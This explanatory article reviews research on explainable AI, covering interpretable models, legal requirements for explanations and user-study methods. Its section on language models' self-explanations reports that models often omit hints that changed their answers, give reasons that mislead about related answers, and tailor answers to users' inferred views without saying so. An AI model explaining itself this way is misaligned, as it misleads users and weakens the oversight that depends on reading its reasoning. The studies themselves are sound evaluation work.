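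Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI separates explanations further from the model's computation. In a talk summarised by Stumpf and colleagues, he defined an explanation as a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. Similarly, a mathematician may guess a result and prove it later, and the proof justifies the result without describing the guess. In the system built by Clark's group, a language model writes a chain of facts and inferences leading to its answer, and the software then queries the model about each one separately to check that the model accepts it. Clark calls such an explanation faithful because it matches what the model accepts, even though it may not match how the model found the answer.

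For a reader who only wants to know whether a conclusion is true, such an argument may be better than a description of the computation, because the reader can check each step. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a decision was made properly. A lender could give a sound argument for refusing an applicant based on income and debt, even if the model had actually used race.

Clark's approach could also have hidden the asthma problem. A doctor who asked why the model rated a patient with asthma as low risk might have received a reasonable argument based on the patient's youth and normal temperature. But one of Clark's own criteria for a good explanation is that it helps the user predict the system's answers to other questions. This argument would fail that criterion, because the doctor would mispredict the model's scores for other patients with asthma.

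### Interpretable models and layered explanations

An interpretable model avoids part of the conflict, because it needs no separate explanation that could lead people to trust the model more than they should. This is one reason Rudin prefers such models to post-hoc explanations. Results from Caruana and colleagues support her view that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes on tabular data.

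| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model did best on pneumonia and about as well as boosted trees, a black-box model, on hospital returns. The original neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so the additive model came close to them too.

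But interpretable models don't guarantee plausible reasons, as the asthma pattern shows. Their advantage is that people can see a bad reason and remove it. In the additive model, a doctor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs still require careful reading, because they show correlations and the graph for one feature can change if someone retrains the model with another feature added or removed.

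Interpretable models are not always easy to understand either, as the experiment by Xuan and colleagues showed. People can interpret a model with 4,456 terms one graph at a time, but nobody can take in the whole model. No readable model can replace a large language model.

Layered explanations are a better answer to the problem of length. The reader gets a short explanation first and can ask for more detail. For the refused applicant in the toy loan model, the layers could be:

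1. The lender refused the loan because of low income combined with high debt. Neither alone would have led to a refusal.
2. The score was 70. Without the high debt it would have been 30, and without the low income it would have been 20. The lender refuses applicants with 40 or more.
3. The full scoring table.

Each layer leaves out some of what follows but doesn't contradict it, so an explanation can be both comprehensible and faithful as long as it is clear about what it covers. Faithfulness can still conflict with plausibility. If the model relies on a bad reason, every faithful layer that mentions that reason will look wrong, as it should.

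The top layer has to be safe to read on its own, because many people will read nothing else. Meske and colleagues noted that caregivers often stopped reading long texts after the first sentence. If the asthma effect appeared only in the third layer, few doctors would find it.

There is little evidence on how well layers work in practice. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore several explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people is a very small sample, and the software provided information about race only if someone thought to ask for it.

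### What official texts require

Official texts on explanations generally ask for both standards. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, set out four principles:

- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
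- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was built for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

NIST distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. "Asthma lowers this patient's risk" can therefore be an accurate explanation of a dangerous recommendation. NIST's principles are not legally binding, and they don't set a minimum accuracy for simplified explanations.

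EU law is binding and supports the same conclusion. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's requirement of "meaningful information" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, so the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

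The court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual gives this information directly, unlike the SHAP chart for the toy model.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems a right to an explanation. They can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't mention faithfulness, but an explanation that misstated the system's role would hardly satisfy it. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

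It is unclear whether people can already use this right. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that an amending law passed that summer did not change it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply. Until the point is settled, an applicant refused by an automated system can rely more safely on the GDPR.

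## Explanations that language models write about themselves

A language model can easily produce an explanation that is concise and intelligible, as the EU court requires. It is much harder to tell whether the explanation describes how the model reached its decision.

Suppose a lender replaces its scoring formula with a language model, and the model writes, "I refused the application because of low income combined with high debt." A reader can check such a sentence against the scoring table in the toy model, but the language model has no such table. LIME and SHAP at least run the model on altered inputs before they report which features matter. A language model generates its explanation one word at a time, like any other text, and nothing in this process checks the explanation against what caused the refusal. The model might write the same sentence if the applicant's name had been the deciding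 factor.

Training almost automatically makes language models' explanations of themselves sound plausible, a quality that Jin and colleagues rejected as a standard for heatmaps. The models learn to imitate people explaining human decisions, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) note in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. Developers often train them further on people's ratings of their responses, and people tend to prefer detailed ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) think this is probably why chatbots give reasons without being asked.

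### Reasons before and after the answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Because the model generates each word from the text so far, this reasoning can influence the answer, while reasons written afterward cannot. Researchers often call these later reasons "post-hoc" too, but here the word means "after the answer" rather than "after training".

A chain of thought is therefore more likely to be faithful, but the answer can still depend on something the written steps leave out. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answers changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect varied substantially from task to task. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning has been corrupted, the written steps probably didn't determine the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible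 in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found in tests of arithmetic that many recent models can also solve problems with reasoning that never appears in the text.

Most users never see the full chain of thought. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show them a summary instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). A summary can omit parts of the chain of thought.

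### The hint test

To find out whether a model's reasons omit something that mattered, researchers add a known influence and look for it in the text. Young did this in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
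4. Check whether the model's reasons acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a model first answers B, then switches to C when the question includes a hint that the professor favours C. If the model justifies C only on scientific grounds, its explanation omits the hint that changed its answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the model acknowledges the hint in its explanation.

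Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. By Young's account, they found that models followed biases in the question, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

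Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models were not consistently more faithful.

Young scored every case with two methods. In the first, a language model judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. The second searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other language models.

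| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
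| Someone obtained this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Nearly all the chains of thought seem to have mentioned the professor, but the judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A model can mention a hint and then write its reasoning as if the hint had made no difference, and researchers have to decide whether that counts as faithful.

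Such decisions make it hard to compare studies. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly a later version of the model, so the higher figure is not evidence that reasoning has become more faithful.

A rough keyword search found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suspects that models systematically suppress the information. Final answers may also omit it because they are shorter, but either way, someone who reads only the answer doesn't learn about the hint.

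### Hints in emails and notes

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested an influence that is less artificial than a professor's opinion inside an exam question and more likely to matter to users. Many assistants can now look up a person's emails or notes, which may reveal what the person would like to hear. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the emails or notes show whether the user is liberal or conservative.

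The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They varied whether the clue to the user's preference was in the user's message or came from a tool, such as an email search, and whether the clue was a plain summary or raw material. Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference. For those answers, they checked whether the chain of thought included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the clue.

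All 15 models stated this decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but confirmed both patterns, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates.

Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source didn't solve the problem. The gap in unstated tailoring between clues from tools and clues in the user's message narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, unstated tailoring increased for clues in the user's message.

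Both recent studies used open-weight models, whose full reasoning researchers can read. Outsiders studying the leading closed models depend more on what the developers publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that none of the leading developers reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI reported some tests, but ran and presented them differently.

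The hint test can show that an explanation omits one particular influence, but an explanation that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else. The test also provides no cases to examine when a model is too capable to be misled by the hint.

### Predicting the model's other answers

A broader test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. The reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question.

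In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered "no" when asked. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would mislead a reader about how the model answers a related question.

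On questions like this, readers' inferences from GPT-4's explanations matched its actual answers 81% of the time when the reasons came before the answer and 84% when they came after. Guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers had expected reasons written first to do better but found no clear difference.

They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. These ratings barely correlated with how well an explanation predicted the model's answers (about 0.01 to 0.02). Noise in the ratings can't fully account for this, because different people's ratings correlated with each other at nearly 0.4. So a reader who picks the more convincing of two explanations is no more likely to pick the one that describes the model accurately.

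A figure such as 81% doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because readers might have predicted many of the answers without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore describes a two-phase test. The predictor makes a first prediction after seeing everything except the explanation, then predicts again with the explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the same comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and divided the improvement by the largest one possible:

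normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The related cases came from real records and differed from the original in at most two features. Explanations from every model improved predictions of its answers on these related cases, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This comparison is the best evidence that such explanations carry some information about the model that wrote them.

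However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor got the related case wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

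The predictors in the study by Mayne and colleagues were five language models, and people may benefit less from the explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the two-phase test with 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Language models doing a similar task improved by about 15 points or more on average, though part of the difference may be because the models could decline to guess. Until someone repeats the study by Mayne and colleagues with people, its results are weak evidence about whether a loan officer would make better predictions.

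### How written explanations affect readers

Many readers take the reasons a model gives as an account of how it reached its answer. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions, and nine of them interpreted at least some of its responses this way. Clickable sources and step-by-step layouts encouraged this interpretation. Three participants, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected it.

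Longer explanations also make readers more confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; journal version January 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. These models are now old, but the results concern how people read explanations.

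In one experiment, researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest responses gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants were least confident in answers without explanations and most confident in those with long ones. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that they rated a random right answer above a random wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

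Statements of uncertainty helped participants more than reasons did. A model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but users normally don't see them. In cases where the confidence expressed in the wording happened to match these probabilities, participants were better at judging how reliable the answers were. But their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because few of them knew enough to correct the model.

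Kim and colleagues measured what readers do with an explanation. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no factual questions and a response to each from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. Some responses included an explanation, some had links to sources, and some had both.

| Participants' correct answers | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
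| When the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to adopt the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Sources helped in both cases, so they were the better addition here. Explanations would be more useful with an AI that is nearly always right, because readers would benefit from following it more often. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the low accuracy in the bottom row is not typical.

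Some flawed explanations helped readers notice an error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time after a contradictory explanation and 16.7% after a consistent one.

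Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of written explanation for readers who cannot check the answers themselves. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were correct.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
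| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasons for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that chains of thought persuade people regardless of whether the answer is correct. Its figures don't support this, because participants who saw the chain of thought accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The conclusion fits one-sided reasons written after the answer somewhat better, since these increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Showing reasons both for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by 7 points, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even this drop could be due to chance.

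Participants also rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided reasons and 56.5% of the chains of thought. But DeepSeek-R1 had produced the answers on its own, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided reasons for them afterward.

### Checking reasons against facts

Defenders of written explanations can cite Peter Clark's view that an explanation is an argument for the answer, which readers can check even if it doesn't describe the model's computation. For example, however the model reached its "yes", a reader can confirm that about half of South Americans live in Brazil by dividing 213 million by 430 million.

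This reply works for tasks in which the reasons, if true, settle the answer. Readers can check each step of arithmetic or a mathematical proof, and they can look up the claims behind a factual answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates the question into a program and a computer then runs it. Because the program produces the answer, it is a faithful explanation of how the answer was computed, although the model may have translated the question wrongly. The method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can put into code.

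Users also often don't check sources even when they can. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, participants who clicked gave the correct answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

The reply fails for predictions and judgement calls, which make up most of the decisions in this debate. A loan applicant may have a low income and high debt, as the model wrote, but those facts don't establish that the applicant will default or that the lender should refuse the loan. They also don't show that the model would have decided differently without the debt.

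The lender can test whether the debt was necessary for the refusal by submitting the same application again without it. If the model still refuses, the debt was not necessary, however reasonable it sounded as an explanation. Changing only the applicant's name would similarly test for an influence that the written reasons leave out, but an applicant who has only the refusal letter can't run either test.

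## How explanation quality is measured with users

Researchers can check an explanation that cites an applicant's debt by resubmitting the loan application without the debt and seeing whether the model's decision changes. To learn whether the explanation helps a loan officer, they have to test it with people. They have to choose the participants, the task and what to measure, and a bad choice can make a useless explanation look good.

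Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluation into three levels, and their scheme is still popular.

| Level | Who does what | Example for the toy lender |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task | Loan officers decide on applications |
| Human-grounded | People, often laypeople, do a simplified task | Online volunteers predict the model's decisions about invented applicants |
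| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part, and a program computes a score | Software runs the deletion test |

Application-grounded studies give the most direct evidence. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes one at the financial start-up Feedzai. Researchers had fraud analysts review past online purchases whose right answers they already knew, then compared analysts who saw explanations with analysts who saw only the model's score.

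Simplified tasks cost less because laypeople are easier to recruit than fraud analysts. These tasks suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept functional evaluation when a method is immature, when an experiment with people would be unethical, or when earlier studies with people have validated the measure being computed. For example, a researcher who scores explanations by how short they are needs evidence that shorter ones help people.

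Evaluations that use simplified tasks or no human participants are useful only if their results predict what happens in real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed this as an open problem in 2017, and later experiments suggest that the predictions can be wrong.

### What researchers measure

In a talk summarised by Stumpf and colleagues, Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, complains that researchers now test explanations on every general criterion they can think of instead of asking what the explanations are for.

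Most measures that involve users are versions of the following six.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | A good result is possible even if |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Participants rate the explanation | It contains no information |
| Reported trust | Participants rate the system | The system doesn't deserve trust |
| Perceived understanding | Participants rate their own understanding | They have misunderstood the model |
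| Forward simulation | Participants predict the model's output | They can't tell when the output is wrong |
| Reliance | Researchers compare decisions with the model's advice | Participants would have decided the same way alone |
| Joint performance | Researchers count the correct decisions | The advice helped and the explanation didn't |

Satisfaction is easy to measure but is weak evidence of whether an explanation is useful. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether satisfaction ratings can distinguish useful explanations from placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information. They asked 189 people in the US to choose the age at which someone should claim Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over a lifetime. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each one. A third also read a useful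 explanation, for instance that a person with a long life ahead should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third read a placebo, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest read no explanation. All three groups then did ten test cases without help.

In the test, participants who had read useful explanations were off by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for the placebo group and 2.9 years for the group with no explanations. The difference between useful explanations and placebos was statistically significant. Yet these two groups were equally satisfied with the software, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A satisfaction survey alone would not have detected the difference in usefulness. The explanations covered the rules of the task rather than how a black-box model reached its outputs, so the result may not carry over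 to SHAP charts.

Trust ratings have a different problem, because more trust is not always better. The law students who trusted the biased bail model after reading misleading rules would have counted as a success on this measure. Stumpf and colleagues also distinguish trust from reliance, a behaviour that researchers can observe. A loan officer with a long queue may rely on a system without trusting it. As an alternative to questionnaires, Stumpf and colleagues suggest letting participants bet on whether the model's output is correct.

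The questionnaires are often weak. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that several measured trust with a single statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation", which can't capture the different parts of trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) adds that very few studies in human-computer interaction check whether their questions measure what they are supposed to measure.

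To measure understanding, Stumpf and colleagues recommend collecting people's own ratings of their understanding, their answers to test questions, and their confidence in each answer. Researchers can then spot overconfidence, which Xuan and colleagues found even in readers of perfectly faithful explanations. How deep the test questions should go depends on the user. A loan officer mainly needs to know how to use the system, including which changes would turn a refusal into an approval, rather than how it works internally.

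Forward simulation is the best-known test of understanding. Participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not it is right. Rong and colleagues list several variants, in which participants pick the case with the highest score, judge whether raising a feature raises the score, or predict when the model will be wrong. In another variant, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call counterfactual simulation, participants find a change to the input that would change the output. For the refused applicant in the toy loan model, clearing the debt would be a correct answer.

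A high score at predicting a model's outputs is evidence that an explanation helped only if it is higher than the score of people who had no explanation. If a lending model approves 90% of applicants, a participant who always predicts "approve" is right 90% of the time. The test should also include cases the model gets wrong, because otherwise participants can predict its answers by working out the correct ones themselves.

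But a loan officer could get a perfect score by learning to predict all of the toy model's refusals, and still not know which refusals are mistakes.

The right measure depends on the user's job. For an auditor, Stumpf and colleagues consider reliance and joint performance irrelevant. They put understanding first, along with explanations that are faithful, stable and cover as many cases as possible. For a developer, the main question is whether explanations lead to a better model than the developer would have built without them. For a decision-maker, reliance and joint performance matter most.

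### Reliance and joint performance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers can express both as shares:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. If they do this well enough, they achieve complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone:

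joint accuracy > the higher of (the person's accuracy alone, the AI's accuracy alone)

A worked example shows why researchers need all of these numbers. Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 80 of them. One group of people sees only the advice, and a similar group also sees explanations.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
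| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 72% | 92% |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Under-reliance | 16/80 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Over-reliance | 8/20 = 40% | 16/20 = 80% |

Accuracy and agreement both rose with explanations, but over-reliance doubled. A researcher who measured only accuracy and agreement would miss this and report a success. People with explanations got 80 cases right, the same as the AI alone, so they would have done as well without explanations if told to follow the AI every time.

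The number of correct decisions in such a task follows a simple rule:

correct decisions = the AI's correct answers − right advice rejected + wrong advice rejected

For the two groups this gives 80 − 16 + 12 = 76 and 80 − 4 + 4 = 80. So people improve on the AI only if they reject more wrong advice than right advice. The explanations made people reject less of both. If people had rejected less right advice but still rejected 12 pieces of wrong advice, they would have made 80 − 4 + 12 = 88 correct decisions.

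The gain of four decisions also depends on how good the AI is. Suppose it gets worse, perhaps because the economy changes, and is right in only 60 of 100 cases. If people still follow right and wrong advice at the same rates, the group without explanations makes 48 + 24 = 72 correct decisions and the group with explanations makes 57 + 8 = 65, so the same explanations would now do harm. Researchers who measured only accuracy, and not over-reliance, would miss this risk.

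Agreement is a poor measure of reliance for another reason. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that it counts cases in which people would have reached the same answer on their own. Many researchers therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice, then ask for a final decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula for how often people change their minds:

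switch fraction = decisions switched to agree with the AI / decisions with initial disagreement

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the AI's number. A loan officer who first puts the risk of default at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

The switch fraction doesn't separate good switches from bad ones, so *Knowing About Knowing* adds two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Suppose a loan officer disagrees with the AI on 30 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right on 20 of them and the officer on the other 10. The officer switches in 15 of the 20 and in 6 of the 10. The switch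 fraction is 21/30, or 70%. Relative AI reliance is 75%, but relative self-reliance is only 40%, because the officer gave up 6 of the 10 correct answers.

Asking people for an initial decision may change the behaviour that researchers want to observe. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people made the best final decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. A loan officer who normally sees the score straight away may rely on it more than they would in a study that asks for their own decision first.

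All of these formulas also require knowing which advice was right. Lenders only partly know this, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. They therefore can't calculate over-reliance for refusals from their records.

### When easier measures mislead

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran two versions of one experiment to test whether simplified tasks and ratings predict real decisions. Participants recruited online saw 24 photographs of plates of food. For each photograph, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time.

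In the simplified version, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, a task called forward simulation. They also saw the plate's true fat content, so they didn't need to know anything about nutrition. In the realistic version, 102 other people answered the question themselves. Most had the AI's advice and explanations, while smaller groups had only the advice or no AI.

Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates the AI identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw both kinds.

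| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trusted this one more | 58% | 42% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred this one | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: trusted this one more | 35% | 65% |
| Deciding: preferred this one | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

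People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the explanation based on similar plates, while people who made their own decisions preferred the one based on ingredients. A company that chose between them using the simplified prediction task would have picked the one its users liked less. The prediction scores also showed no difference between the two explanations, although they had quite different effects on real decisions.

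Ratings from the realistic task were no better as a guide. Participants trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but these made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. On a question with two possible answers, they followed the AI's wrong advice 52% of the time with ingredient lists and 37% of the time with similar plates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so the researchers found the problem only by analysing the cases with wrong advice separately.

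Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People can accept the AI's advice without studying the explanation, but they have to study it to predict what the AI will decide. Participants found the ingredients more demanding in this prediction task. The researchers didn't test the idea directly, but a smaller study fits it. In that study, 11 people did the realistic task while saying their thoughts aloud, which probably made them study the explanations more closely. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the simplified task. Thinking aloud, a standard way to evaluate software, can therefore also give a misleading picture of normal use.

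Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the evidence comes from one topic, two explanations and an AI whose answers the researchers had written. It shows that simplified tasks and ratings can mislead researchers, but not how often. In their review, Rong and colleagues also found several studies in which people's ratings of their trust or understanding didn't match their behaviour.

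### What a sound study needs

Few papers on explainable AI involve users, and many user studies measure the right thing but are too poorly designed to support a conclusion. Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 papers with user studies and found that most had no baseline comparison, no placebo explanations and no discussion of limitations. Most were also hard to reproduce, and their participants and settings bore little resemblance to those in real use.

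Rong and colleagues point out that a comparison between two explanation methods always has a winner, even if neither method helps anyone. The most important baseline is a group that gets the AI's advice without explanations. In the food experiment, people without any AI were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With advice alone they were right 68% of the time, and with advice and explanations 74%. Without the advice-only group, explanations would have seemed to add 28 percentage points, although 22 of those came from the advice. Even the best group did no better than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

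A placebo group tests whether an explanation's content has an effect beyond that of showing people any text. Text on the screen can make a system seem more competent, and taking time to read it may make people think harder. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used placebos in a study that taught people chess. After a recommended move, some participants read the placebo "This move is the most advantageous", which they could have guessed from the recommendation. Others read an explanation that gave the reason for the move, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

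Shymanski and colleagues expected that almost any explanation would satisfy people more than none. In their pension experiment, however, people who read placebo explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who read nothing. They also cite a small study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebos did increase trust in a nutrition app, about as much as real explanations did. It is hard to predict when a placebo will have an effect, so researchers should include one.

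Some studies use random explanations instead, such as a heatmap with bright patches in arbitrary places. These are a weaker control because they can mislead users. A real heatmap may beat a random one only because the random one did harm. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing a method's explanations with ones written by people, which shows how much the method could improve.

Studies also need enough cases in which the AI is wrong. If an AI is right 95% of the time and each participant sees 20 cases, each will see one error on average, which is too few to measure over-reliance. Researchers often add more errors, but people who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The order of cases matters too. Rong and colleagues describe a study in which people who saw the system's weaknesses first used its explanations less than people who saw its strengths first.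 Buçinca and colleagues varied the food but put the AI's six errors at the same positions for every participant.

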